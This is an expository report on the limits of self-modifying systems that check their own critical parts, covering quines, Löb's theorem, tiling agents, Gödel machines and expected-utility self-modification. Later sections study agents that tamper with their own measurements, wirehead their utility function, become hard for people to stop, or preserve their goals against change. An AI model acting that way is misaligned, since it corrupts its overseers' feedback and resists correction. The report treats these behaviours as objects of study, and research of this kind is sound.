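# Limits on a system checking and changing its own critical parts

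## What it means for a system to check and change itself

A self-modifying system can change its own code, instructions or goals, or build its own successor. Simple examples have existed for a long time. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run, routinely compile their own next version, and some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection. The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine clever enough to design better machines could set off a run of ever better designs. More recently, researchers have built modest versions of such machines by letting agents rewrite parts of their own software. Agents are programs that call a language model and use tools to reach a goal.

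A system that changes itself needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and it usually has to use one of its own parts to do this. If that part is faulty, the system may accept a bad change or reject one that would fix the fault.

A system "inspecting itself" can mean three different things, and how serious the limits are depends on which one the system is trying to do. *Reading* means obtaining its own description, such as its source code. *Verifying* means finding out whether the thing described does what it should. *Editing* means replacing part of the description and getting the new version to run. A system can easily succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a programmer opens a text editor's source code in that same editor, finds the bug that breaks the "save" command, and types the correction, but then cannot save it. The editor read its own source code and the programmer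 verified it, but the editing failed.

### Reading is the easy part

It can look as though reading ought to be impossible. A program that contained a full description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. But short programs that print their own source code exist in every general-purpose programming language. Programmers call them quines, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Here is one in Python:

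```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template's own text belongs. The second line fills that gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (Inside the template, `%%` stands for a single percent sign and `\n` for a line break.) The output is an exact copy of the two lines, and the program never opens its own file. It avoids an endless regress by using the template twice, once as a pattern to fill in and once as plain text to copy.

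John von Neumann had found the same device in the 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his machine as having three modules. One builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order. The blueprint describes all three modules. The builder makes the new machine's body and the copier supplies its blueprint, so the new machine can reproduce in turn.

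Quines are one instance of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) states it informally as "A program can have access to its own description". More exactly, for any mechanical procedure that turns program texts into program texts and always finishes, there is some program that behaves exactly like the program the procedure makes from its text. If the procedure turns a text *x* into the program "print *x*", the theorem guarantees a quine. If it turns *x* into "count the letters in *x*", the theorem guarantees a program that counts its own letters. A programmer can therefore write "fetch my own source code" as a step in any program and be sure that some finite program carries it out.

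Kleene's proof takes two lines, and Moschovakis (2010) remarks in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* that it "has always seemed too short and tricky". It uses the same trick as the quine. Suppose a program should do some job on its own text. The proof starts with a program A that has a blank for a program text *t*. A first computes the text that results from filling *t*'s blank with *t* itself, and then does the job on that text. When A's blank is filled with A, the first step produces "A with its blank filled by A", which is the text of the program now running.

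Several writers claim that a system cannot contain a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that modelled its surroundings in every detail would have to model itself too, and that the self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that a system that needs all its memory to model itself has none left to record the output. These claims are compatible with quines, because a quine reproduces only a text, which is short and does not change. A complete model of a running system would include everything in its memory at each moment, and a machine of fixed size has no room for that.

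Besides printing its own text, a program can run that text on a simulator for a set number of steps, a construction that Zhang and colleagues build on. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish. But simulating a thousand steps on one input shows only what the program does in those steps on that input. Even the text can be a poor guide, since a compiler may have hidden behaviour that its source code doesn't show. A program can therefore obtain its own description without establishing whether it works properly.

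### A spell-checker and its own dictionary

The simplest kind of spell-checker looks up each word of a document in its dictionary and flags any word it doesn't find. If someone has mistakenly entered "recieve" in the dictionary instead of "receive", running the spell-checker on the dictionary file won't reveal the error, because every word in the file is in the dictionary.

Suppose a spell checker's dictionary lists "recieve" instead of "receive", so the program flags the correct spelling whenever someone uses it in a letter. If the program checks the dictionary against itself, it will flag nothing, because every word it looks up is on the list. It would also flag nothing if the whole dictionary were gibberish, so the result carries no information about spelling. Running the check again or using a faster computer won't help.

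If the program looks up the old dictionary's words in a dictionary that another publisher compiled independently, it flags "recieve" because the second dictionary doesn't contain it. The program does the same lookup as before, and only the source of the standard has changed.

Checking one dictionary against another works best when their publishers work independently. Suppose each publisher has a one in a thousand chance of including a particular misspelling. If they work independently, the chance that both dictionaries contain it is one in a million. If one publisher copied the other's list, the chance is still one in a thousand, and the comparison won't reveal the error. Even a good comparison only finds disagreements, though. The new dictionary may lack a rare word that the old one spells correctly, and someone or something still has to decide which dictionary is right.

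A better spell-checker could catch the error with its own resources, perhaps by applying a rule such as "i before e except after c" or by counting how often each spelling appears in published books. A system with several parts of different origin can therefore use one part to check another, but it can't use a part as the only standard for that same part. If the program can also edit these resources, the check lasts only until it changes the spelling rule or adds "recieve" to the borrowed dictionary so that the warnings stop. An *outside check* is a test, person, tool or earlier version that the system under examination cannot alter. This protects against tampering, whereas protection against shared mistakes requires the check to be independent of the part it examines. A check can easily have one of these properties without the other.

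The same contrast appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Demski and Garrabrant take it from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. In the standard arrangement, feedback on how good a situation is comes from that situation, so a corrupt situation can be "self-aggrandizing". For example, if a reward sensor sticks at its maximum, the broken state looks like the best possible state. In the decoupled arrangement, feedback on a situation comes from a different situation, so the system has a chance of learning the right values even though some of its feedback is wrong.

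### Agents made of parts

Much of the theory of rational choice doesn't address this sort of problem because it puts the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and buttons, so he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. She can therefore think about herself and improve herself, but she can also damage herself, and her goals may change unintentionally in the process.

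The parts of a system may also work against each other. In one deliberately crude design from *Embedded Agency*, one subsystem forms beliefs about the world and another makes plans, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the planner becomes much more capable than the belief-forming subsystem, it may score better by causing false beliefs than by doing its job. Demski and Garrabrant concede that it isn't very realistic to treat subsystems as little agents with their own goals. But the same problem can arise without that assumption, wherever a process pushes a measurement upwards and has some way to interfere with the measuring instrument.

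They also see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. To Emmy, her future self is another part of the environment. This report therefore uses *self-modification* for both a system changing itself and a system building its replacement.

A *critical component* is a part that the system relies on to evaluate or make changes, such as the dictionary or the text editor's "save" command. Yampolskiy reports a concern raised by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis about the structures at the top of a self-improving system. No higher module evaluates them, so it is hard to see how the system could tell whether changing them was an improvement. Yampolskiy adds that bugs that do no visible harm can accumulate across versions until the system starts to evaluate its next version incorrectly. He leaves open whether some parts,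 such as the goals and the verification module, would have to stay fixed, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share. Freezing a part protects it from bad edits but also preserves any flaws it already has. When Yampolskiy wrote, he knew of no working software of the kind he had in mind, so these were arguments about what might happen.

For agents that run on a language model, it matters a great deal which parts can be edited. The model's *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to a text. The *instructions* are ordinary sentences that the model receives along with its task, such as "run the tests before you finish". The *code* is a conventional program that calls the model, carries out its commands, and opens and changes files. Researchers call the code, tools and instructions together the *scaffold*,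 which does not include the weights.

Zhang and colleagues sort self-improving systems by whether they change prompts, stored memories and skills, weights, or scaffold code. Among the systems that change weights, they list GENOME, which applies evolutionary methods to a set of adapter weights. They place the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, under scaffold code. Experiments of that type change code and instructions but not weights.

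When an agent can edit its scaffold but not its language model, the model is itself a critical component, because it reads the old code, writes the new code, and often gives an opinion on the result. Edits to the scaffold can neither damage the model nor fix it. Better instructions or tools may work around a weakness, but any blind spot in the model carries over into the next version. The model is also harder to inspect than the scaffold. The agent can open and read the scaffold like any other text file, but the model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and access to them is far from enough to understand what the model will do.

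### Gates, and what an agent would choose to keep

A proposed change usually has to pass a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects it before it reaches the running system. The gate may be a suite of tests, a human or automated reviewer, a reward model (a model that scores outputs), or a requirement for a proof that the successor will behave well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines two desirable properties of an automatic gate. Here *p* is the present system, *q* is the proposed one, and *J* is how good a system really is. *V*(*p*, *q*) is 1 if the gate accepts the change from *p* to *q*, and 0 if it rejects it.

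- The gate is *sound* if, for every *p* and *q*, *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 implies *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). It never accepts a change that isn't an improvement.
- The gate is *complete* if, for every *p* and *q*, *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) implies *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. It never rejects a change that is an improvement.

Under these definitions, a sound gate must reject even a harmless change that leaves quality the same. Moser and colleagues also allow that no program can compute *J*, since a system's true quality may depend on everything it would ever do. The gate, by contrast, must always stop and give an answer.

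A gate is trivially sound if it rejects every proposal and trivially complete if it accepts every one. The spell-checker's gate can end up rejecting everything by accident. Suppose a dictionary's quality is the number of correct words in it minus the number of misspellings, and each proposal is to delete one word. If the gate allows a deletion only when the current dictionary doesn't list the word, it will never allow any, because every word that could be deleted is listed. The gate is sound, but it never lets the misspelling "recieve" be removed.

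If the gate allows the deletion of any word missing from the other publisher's dictionary, "recieve" can be deleted. But so can "syzygy" if the other publisher left it out, so this gate isn't sound. It isn't complete either, because a misspelling that both dictionaries share will stay. It may still be worth having, as long as it removes more misspellings than good words.

Gates concern single changes. We can also ask what an agent would do with its own way of deciding if it were free to change it. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only construct a successor "that thinks similarly in that regard". His example is an agent that values only paperclips. It builds only successors that value paperclips too, because a successor that valued something else would make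 fewer of them.

An agent that wants only enough paperclips, say a hundred, will approve a successor that also settles for a hundred. But it may equally approve one that makes as many as it can, since that one will presumably also reach a hundred. So settling for enough is not reflectively stable, even though the agent has no objection to it.

Whether stability is good depends on what is stable. Suppose a spell-checker accepts a replacement dictionary only if it lists exactly the same words as the current one. Its word list is then as stable as the paperclip agent's goal. If the current dictionary omits "receive", every later version will also flag that correct spelling as an error.

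## A theorem-proving agent that must approve its successor

The strictest test a gate can apply is to require a mathematical proof that a change is good. An agent that requires such a proof has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself. This happens even though proof seems to avoid the spell-checker's difficulty, since a short program can tell a valid proof from an invalid one on any subject. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) encountered the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, where they modelled agents that build successors much like themselves. They called it the *Löbian obstacle*, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In their terms, a property *tiles* if agents that have it approve only successors that also have it, and the word compares a series of similar agents to a repeating pattern of floor tiles.

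### What the agent has to prove

A formal theory T is a collection of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a rule. T is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. If PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is also consistent, but it isn't sound, because the added axiom is false.

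Suppose an agent runs a pump that fills a water tank, and its goal is to never let the tank overflow. T, the formal theory it uses for proofs, includes an accurate description of the pump and the tank. Each morning the agent reads its instruments and spends an hour looking for a proof in T that one of a hundred pump settings is safe for the day. If it finds a proof, it applies that setting. Otherwise it leaves the pump off, which T proves to be safe.

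One day the agent considers handing tomorrow's work to a successor, S, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Installing S is an action like any other, so the agent needs a proof in T that the tank won't overflow if S is in charge. It can get part of the way:

1. The agent reads S's code and sees that S applies a setting only after finding a proof in T that the setting is safe. So T proves "if S applies setting *b*, then T proves that *b* is safe".
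2. To approve S, the agent needs T to prove "if S applies setting *b*, then *b* is safe".
3. The missing link is "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. T has to prove this link for every setting S might apply, because the agent can't tell today which one S will choose.

The agent can't avoid the fourth step by working out S's choice in advance, because the choice depends on tomorrow's readings. Besides, an agent that could predict all its successor's actions would have little reason to build it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to approve successors on general grounds, without knowing their particular actions.

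Logicians write □X for "T proves X". Proofs are finite texts, and texts can be encoded as numbers, so □X is a statement about numbers that T can express. The missing link has the form □X → X. Anyone who accepts T's axioms would presumably accept this too, and would naturally expect T to prove it.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that T proves □X → X only if T already proves X. It holds for PA and for any stronger theory whose proofs a program can check. The proof relies on three facts about provability in such theories:

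- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. (A program can check the proof of A, and T can reproduce the check.)
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.)
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. (This is fact (a), proved inside T.)

It also needs a sentence L that T proves to be equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Such a sentence refers to its own text, and logicians construct it with the trick that makes quines possible. Now suppose that T proves □X → X. Then T also proves each of these lines:

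1. L ↔ (□L → X), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → X)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → X), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □X), from line 3 by (b).
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □X, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → X, from line 6 and the supposition that □X → X.
8. L, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. X, from lines 7 and 9.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1. So a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

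For the pump agent, T therefore supplies the missing link only for settings that it already proves safe. Suppose setting 100 always floods the tank, and T proves this. To complete the link for setting 100, T would have to prove that it contains no proof that the setting is safe. That would prove T's consistency, which T can't do unless it is inconsistent.

The agent can still rely on any particular proof that it checks. If someone gives it a proof that setting 40 is safe, for example, it can check the proof and apply the setting. But it can't approve in advance all the proofs that S might find.

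### A faster proof checker

Suppose the agent can check a thousand candidate proofs in its hour, and someone offers it a new checker that can check two thousand. The rest of the code stays the same, and T proves that the old and new checkers accept exactly the same texts. A human engineer would install the new checker at once.

The agent can prove that the new version will apply only settings that T proves to be safe. It still cannot conclude that those settings are safe, because T cannot prove that every setting it proves safe is safe. T cannot rule out that candidate number 1,500, which the slower version would never have reached, is a valid proof that setting 100 is safe. The agent could rule this out by checking the extra candidates itself, but they depend on tomorrow's readings. Preparing for every possible reading would mean doing the successor's work many times over.

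The argument doesn't depend on the checker's speed, so the agent can't approve an exact copy of itself either. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models leaving the code alone as a choice that also needs a justification. An agent that applied this standard strictly couldn't justify running its own unchanged code tomorrow. It would have to leave the pump off for good, although nothing is wrong with its code or its theory.

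Requiring proof that the goal will be met may be too strict. Fallenstein and Soares study agents with a lower standard. Each has a *fallback policy*, such as leaving the pump off, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion if it comes with a proof that its expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. But for the agent to approve a successor of the same design, T must prove that any action with such a proof really is at least as good as the successor's fallback. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it proves that *every* available action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

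### The Gödel machine

Ten years before the tiling paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presented a self-improving system based on proofs. Its initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go. It looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than carrying on without it. Schmidhuber calls this statement a *target theorem*. As soon as the searcher finds both the program and the proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

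Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. The option of carrying on without the rewrite includes waiting for any better one the searcher might find later, so a proof that rewriting now is better than carrying on also proves that it is better than waiting. He uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a later rewrite might do damage, since the utility of the present rewrite already takes its later consequences into account.

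The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove for itself. Even consistency isn't always enough. If no finite computation could settle which option has the higher utility, a consistent but unsound theory might prove the wrong answer. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, including cases where undecidability makes a proof impossible, and adds that humans couldn't do much about these cases either. That comparison seems hasty, because engineers often adopt improvements without proof, and many of them work.

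According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Löbian obstacle affects the Gödel machine in two places. When the machine evaluates a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it can't prove that the new machine's theorems will be true. It has the same problem when it evaluates carrying on unchanged, because that also means running a Gödel machine with the same theory. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to "prove" from the inconsistency that some excellent policy was best, and then follow it. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

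Schmidhuber, on the other hand, gives an example much like the faster checker. He writes that it may be easy to prove that the benefit of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines outweighs the small loss from making the change, whatever the exact utilities are. This is plausible if the faster machine makes the same decisions as the slower one, only sooner. The machine can then compare the two programs step by step in T, without settling whether the theorems that guide them are true. He also offers a relaxed target theorem that requires only "at least as good" rather than a strict improvement. But if the faster searcher reaches proofs that the slower one would never have reached, it may make different decisions. The step-by-step comparison then no longer works, and the machine needs the missing link again.

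The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, tests its changes instead of proving them beneficial.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that allow inferring X from "T₀ proves X", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because the axioms of T₇ allow the agent to infer X from "T₆ proves X". But, as Fallenstein and Soares point out, after seven such rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify an eighth.

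Starting from a much higher number postpones the problem, but perhaps not for long. If keeping the same code also counts as approving a successor, an agent that makes a thousand decisions a second would use up a billion theories in under twelve days. It could start with a theory that covers T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest at once, but its first successor would have to use a theory with one particular number, and each later successor a lower one.

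The successors also lose mathematical ability. Goodstein sequences, which grow enormously before they shrink to zero, give an example when the chain is built up from PA instead of ZFC. For each individual starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches zero, but it can't prove the general theorem that this happens for every starting number. The next theory up can prove that theorem, so an agent that steps down to PA loses it, along with any plan that depends on it.

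### Chains that never run out

Making the numbers go up instead would ensure that no agent ran out of successors, but it would also make the theories inconsistent. Suppose T₀ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axiom about T₂, and so on without end. These theories are identical except for their numbering, since raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a proof in T₁. T₀ can prove this, so it can conclude from its axiom about T₁ that whatever T₀ itself proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is then inconsistent.

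Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this argument by attaching a condition to each axiom. The axiom linking theory number *n* to the next theory applies only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a routine calculation confirms this for any given *n*, so every agent in the series can use its axiom. But raising all the indices at once requires proving that the condition holds for every *n*, which is equivalent to proving that ZFC is consistent, and these theories can't do that.

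The resulting theories are consistent, and each agent can approve the next, but T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians believe, then an agent that reasons with T₀ has a false belief about mathematics and may act on it.

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a repair by Fallenstein and Paul Christiano that came out of a workshop in December 2013. It weakens the axiom of theory *n* to "if *n* does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then theory *n* + 1 is consistent." If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and each proves that the next is consistent. From some point on, they also stop losing strength by a standard measure in logic.

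Consistency is a weaker guarantee than the agent originally wanted, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor's theory proves that the tank will never overflow, but the tank overflows on day 90. If the tank follows computable rules, a finite calculation shows the overflow, and the successor's theory can prove the result. The theory would then be inconsistent, because it would prove both that the tank never overflows and that it does. An agent whose theory proves the successor's theory consistent can therefore accept that the tank will never overflow. This works for goals of the form "at every time, some checkable condition holds", which logicians call Π₁ statements. It doesn't work for "the tank will be full some day", since no finite calculation can refute that claim if it is false.

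Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise their total reward over time, as long as later rewards count for less and less. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts a related proof to agents whose environment is described by a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others. In both cases, the agent must be able to prove certain convenient facts about its environment.

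*Parametric polymorphism*, another construction by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, lets every agent in the series use the same theory. They add a symbol *k* for a whole number whose value the theory leaves open. A new axiom allows a limited step from provability to truth: if *k* is greater than zero and the theory proves some statement about *k*, then the statement holds for *k* − 1.

For the pump agent, the goal becomes "no overflow for the next *k* days". If the successor proves that its plan is safe for *k* days, the agent may conclude that the plan is safe for *k* − 1 days. The agent prevents overflow today, which covers the remaining day, so it can approve the successor.

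The theory's designers can show that its axioms remain true whatever whole number *k* stands for, so they can conclude that the tank is safe for any number of days. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it can't even prove that *k* is greater than zero. Its goal also has to mention a number that has no meaning in its world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions show that the obstacle can be avoided, but it is hard to see why anyone would want an agent to hold beliefs like these.

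### The procrastination paradox

The agent can't fill the gap by using a theory which asserts that everything the theory itself proves is true, because Löb's theorem shows that such a theory is inconsistent. A story in Fallenstein and Soares shows how using one could lead the agent to a bad decision.

An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

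An agent using ordinary ZFC avoids this because it can't prove that its future self's conclusions are true. It therefore can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that any way round the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Fallenstein's chain of sound theories avoids the paradox by restricting the agent's goals to Π₁ statements, which excludes "the button gets pressed eventually".

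The paradox depends on an endless series of chances to press the button. If the last chance comes at step 100, the agent at that step has nobody to leave the job to, so it presses the button. Real projects usually have deadlines, but the button is mainly a test of the reasoning, which is bad even if a deadline ensures that the button gets pressed. Each agent relies on the next one's conclusion, and no agent gives a reason for it that doesn't depend on a later agent.

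### What logicians reply

Some logicians dispute the common reading of Gödel's theorem. Sergei Artemov of the City University of New York has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency in the sense that matters. He accepts the theorem but objects to the formula it uses for consistency, "for every number *x*, *x* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1".

PA's axioms hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but also for extensions that add infinitely large "numbers". In some of these extensions, one of the added numbers counts as a proof of 0 = 1, even though it corresponds to no finite proof. According to Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, the formula is therefore stronger than the claim that no finite proof ends in a contradiction. He replaces it with an infinite series of statements: 0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does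 not, and so on. He proves the whole series with a *selector proof*, which combines a procedure that produces a PA proof of any given statement in the series with a single PA proof that the procedure always succeeds.

This doesn't remove the barrier for the pump agent, although Artemov claims that it removes "perceived logical barriers" to AI that verifies itself. Artemov says that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. The agent's rule requires T to prove one sentence that covers every proof the successor might find, and Löb's theorem still rules that out. Artemov also uses explicit reflection, the principle that for any particular text *t*, PA proves "if *t* is a proof of X, then X". This is useful for checking proofs one at a time, which the agent could already do.

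The agent could change its rule to accept a selector proof. It could then approve S, because the selector returns whatever proof S finds, and T proves that this always works. But the agent's new rule would be more permissive than S's, and the agent would want successors with the new rule as well. Such a successor might apply a setting when T proves only that a proof of its safety exists. From this the agent learns that T proves that T proves that the setting is safe, which is one "T proves" more than the new rule allows. Removing the extra layer would require □□X → □X, and Löb's theorem applies to that too, so the new rule gains the agent only one generation of successors.

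Dan Willard, a logician at the University at Albany, constructed consistent theories that do prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because they are very weak. They can express facts about multiplication, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This seriously limits an agent that has to reason about programs. A program that runs a loop of *n* steps *n* times takes *n* × *n* steps, and a theory that can't prove that this number always exists will have difficulty proving that the program always finishes. The agent would also need its successor's theorems to be true, and consistency guarantees this at best for some kinds of statement. Willard's theories show that self-verification is possible in principle, but they are of little use to the pump agent.

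Another option is to give up one of the facts behind Löb's proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. This removes fact (c), so Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. The description fits people reasonably well, but it fits a theorem prover less well, because a program that has found a proof can check that it has found one. The proposal therefore changes the kind of agent more than it helps the original one.

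In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) replaces provability with "assertibility", a notion of being entitled to assert a statement. This resolves several related puzzles, but Weaver finds self-modification harder, because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the second might make. He suggests letting the second agent find proofs for the first to use, but forbidding it to act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. For the pump agent, the new checker would find candidate proofs and the old one would verify them before anything happened to the pump. This sacrifices some of the improvement for safety, which would often be a good tradeoff.

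### Judging a successor without proof

The agent could also approve a successor without proving that it will achieve the goal. Its gate could check only that S applies a setting solely when T proves it safe, and that S builds only successors that meet the same condition. The agent can establish this by reading S's code. If its engineers are confident that T is sound, they can be confident that the pump will stay safe for any number of generations. But the rule then becomes a frozen part. The agent could never move to a better theory, or to a successor that ensures safety in some other way, even if this would clearly serve its goal.

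An outside checker could approve the agents instead. Using T₁, it can prove that T₀'s theorems are true, so it can approve any number of T₀ agents in succession. The obstacle arises only when each agent must approve the next with the same theory they both use to act. The checker can't use T₁ to prove that T₁ is sound, so its users need some other reason to rely on it.

Mathematicians accept Peano arithmetic (PA) because its axioms seem plainly true and more than a century of use has turned up no contradiction, even though PA can't prove itself sound. An agent could judge its own theory, or its successor, on the same kind of evidence. On this view, the Löbian obstacle comes from unreasonably requiring a proof of soundness.

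Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic on source code when they need to be very sure of something, though they agree that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. An agent that rewrites itself often would need to be very sure, because if each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, a million rewrites have about a 63% chance of doing it at least once. They also point out that replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove every problem of self-reference. Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to get around the Löbian obstacle, but the procrastination paradox arises in it in almost the same form. Still, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle itself does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities,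 though he did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

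## Agents that judge changes by expected utility

An agent can judge a change to itself by its *expected utility*, without proving that the change is an improvement. To calculate this, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by how good that outcome would be (its *utility*) and adds up the results. It makes the change if the total is higher with the change than without it.

Suppose the pump agent judges changes by expected utility, and someone offers it the faster proof checker. A day of safe pumping is worth 1, a day with the pump off is worth 0, and a flood is worth −1,000. The old checker finds a proof on 80% of days and the new one on 90%. The agent also believes that a setting proved safe has a one-in-a-million chance of flooding the tank. It therefore expects about 0.799 a day from the old checker and about 0.899 from the new one, so it installs the new one. It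 accepts a small risk that its theory is unsound, whereas the theorem-proving agent had to rule that risk out.

### What replaces the proof

Armstrong argued that Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities. Such a counterpart would replace "T proves X" with "I give X a probability of at least 0.9". If it held, the agent could prove "if I give X a probability of at least 0.9, then X is true" only when it could already prove X.

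An agent that knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove the sentence "If I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false, without being able to prove 0 = 1 itself. A theorem-proving agent can't prove the matching sentence, "If I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it can't prove that no proof of 0 = 1 exists.

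Löb's original argument also fails, because it needs fact (c), that if T proves a statement, T also proves that it proves the statement. An agent can't know its own probabilities that exactly. Consider the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 0.3", and suppose the agent knows exactly what probability it gives the sentence. If the probability is 0.2, the agent knows that the sentence is true and should give it 1. If it is 0.4, the agent knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0. The agent can avoid the contradiction by knowing its probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero, and this margin is enough to block Löb's argument.

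The agent still needs some reason to expect its successor to make good decisions. The one-in-a-million figure came from the agent's own beliefs, and its opinion of any successor will too. When Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic system appeared, Yudkowsky cautioned in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that it was too early to call the Löbian obstacle resolved. Calling it resolved would require a version of the system that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

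### Which goals judge the future

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to keep its goals, for the same reason that the paperclip agent builds only successors that value paperclips. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates expected utility.

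At each time step in this model, the agent takes an action in the world and chooses the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use from the next step on. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Its total expected utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one does. Its utility function doesn't reward or punish the modifications themselves.

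One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps trying to win, and only one if it stops caring. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future game with the utility function it will have by then.
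- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing the moves.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts that the modified agent will choose the moves.

| Agent | Expected score without the command | Expected score with the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Replaces its goal |
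| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 60 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is an optimal policy in every situation. In the worst case, the agent then tries only to survive and keep its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop. An ignorant agent has no reason to damage itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but every policy it switches to still chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

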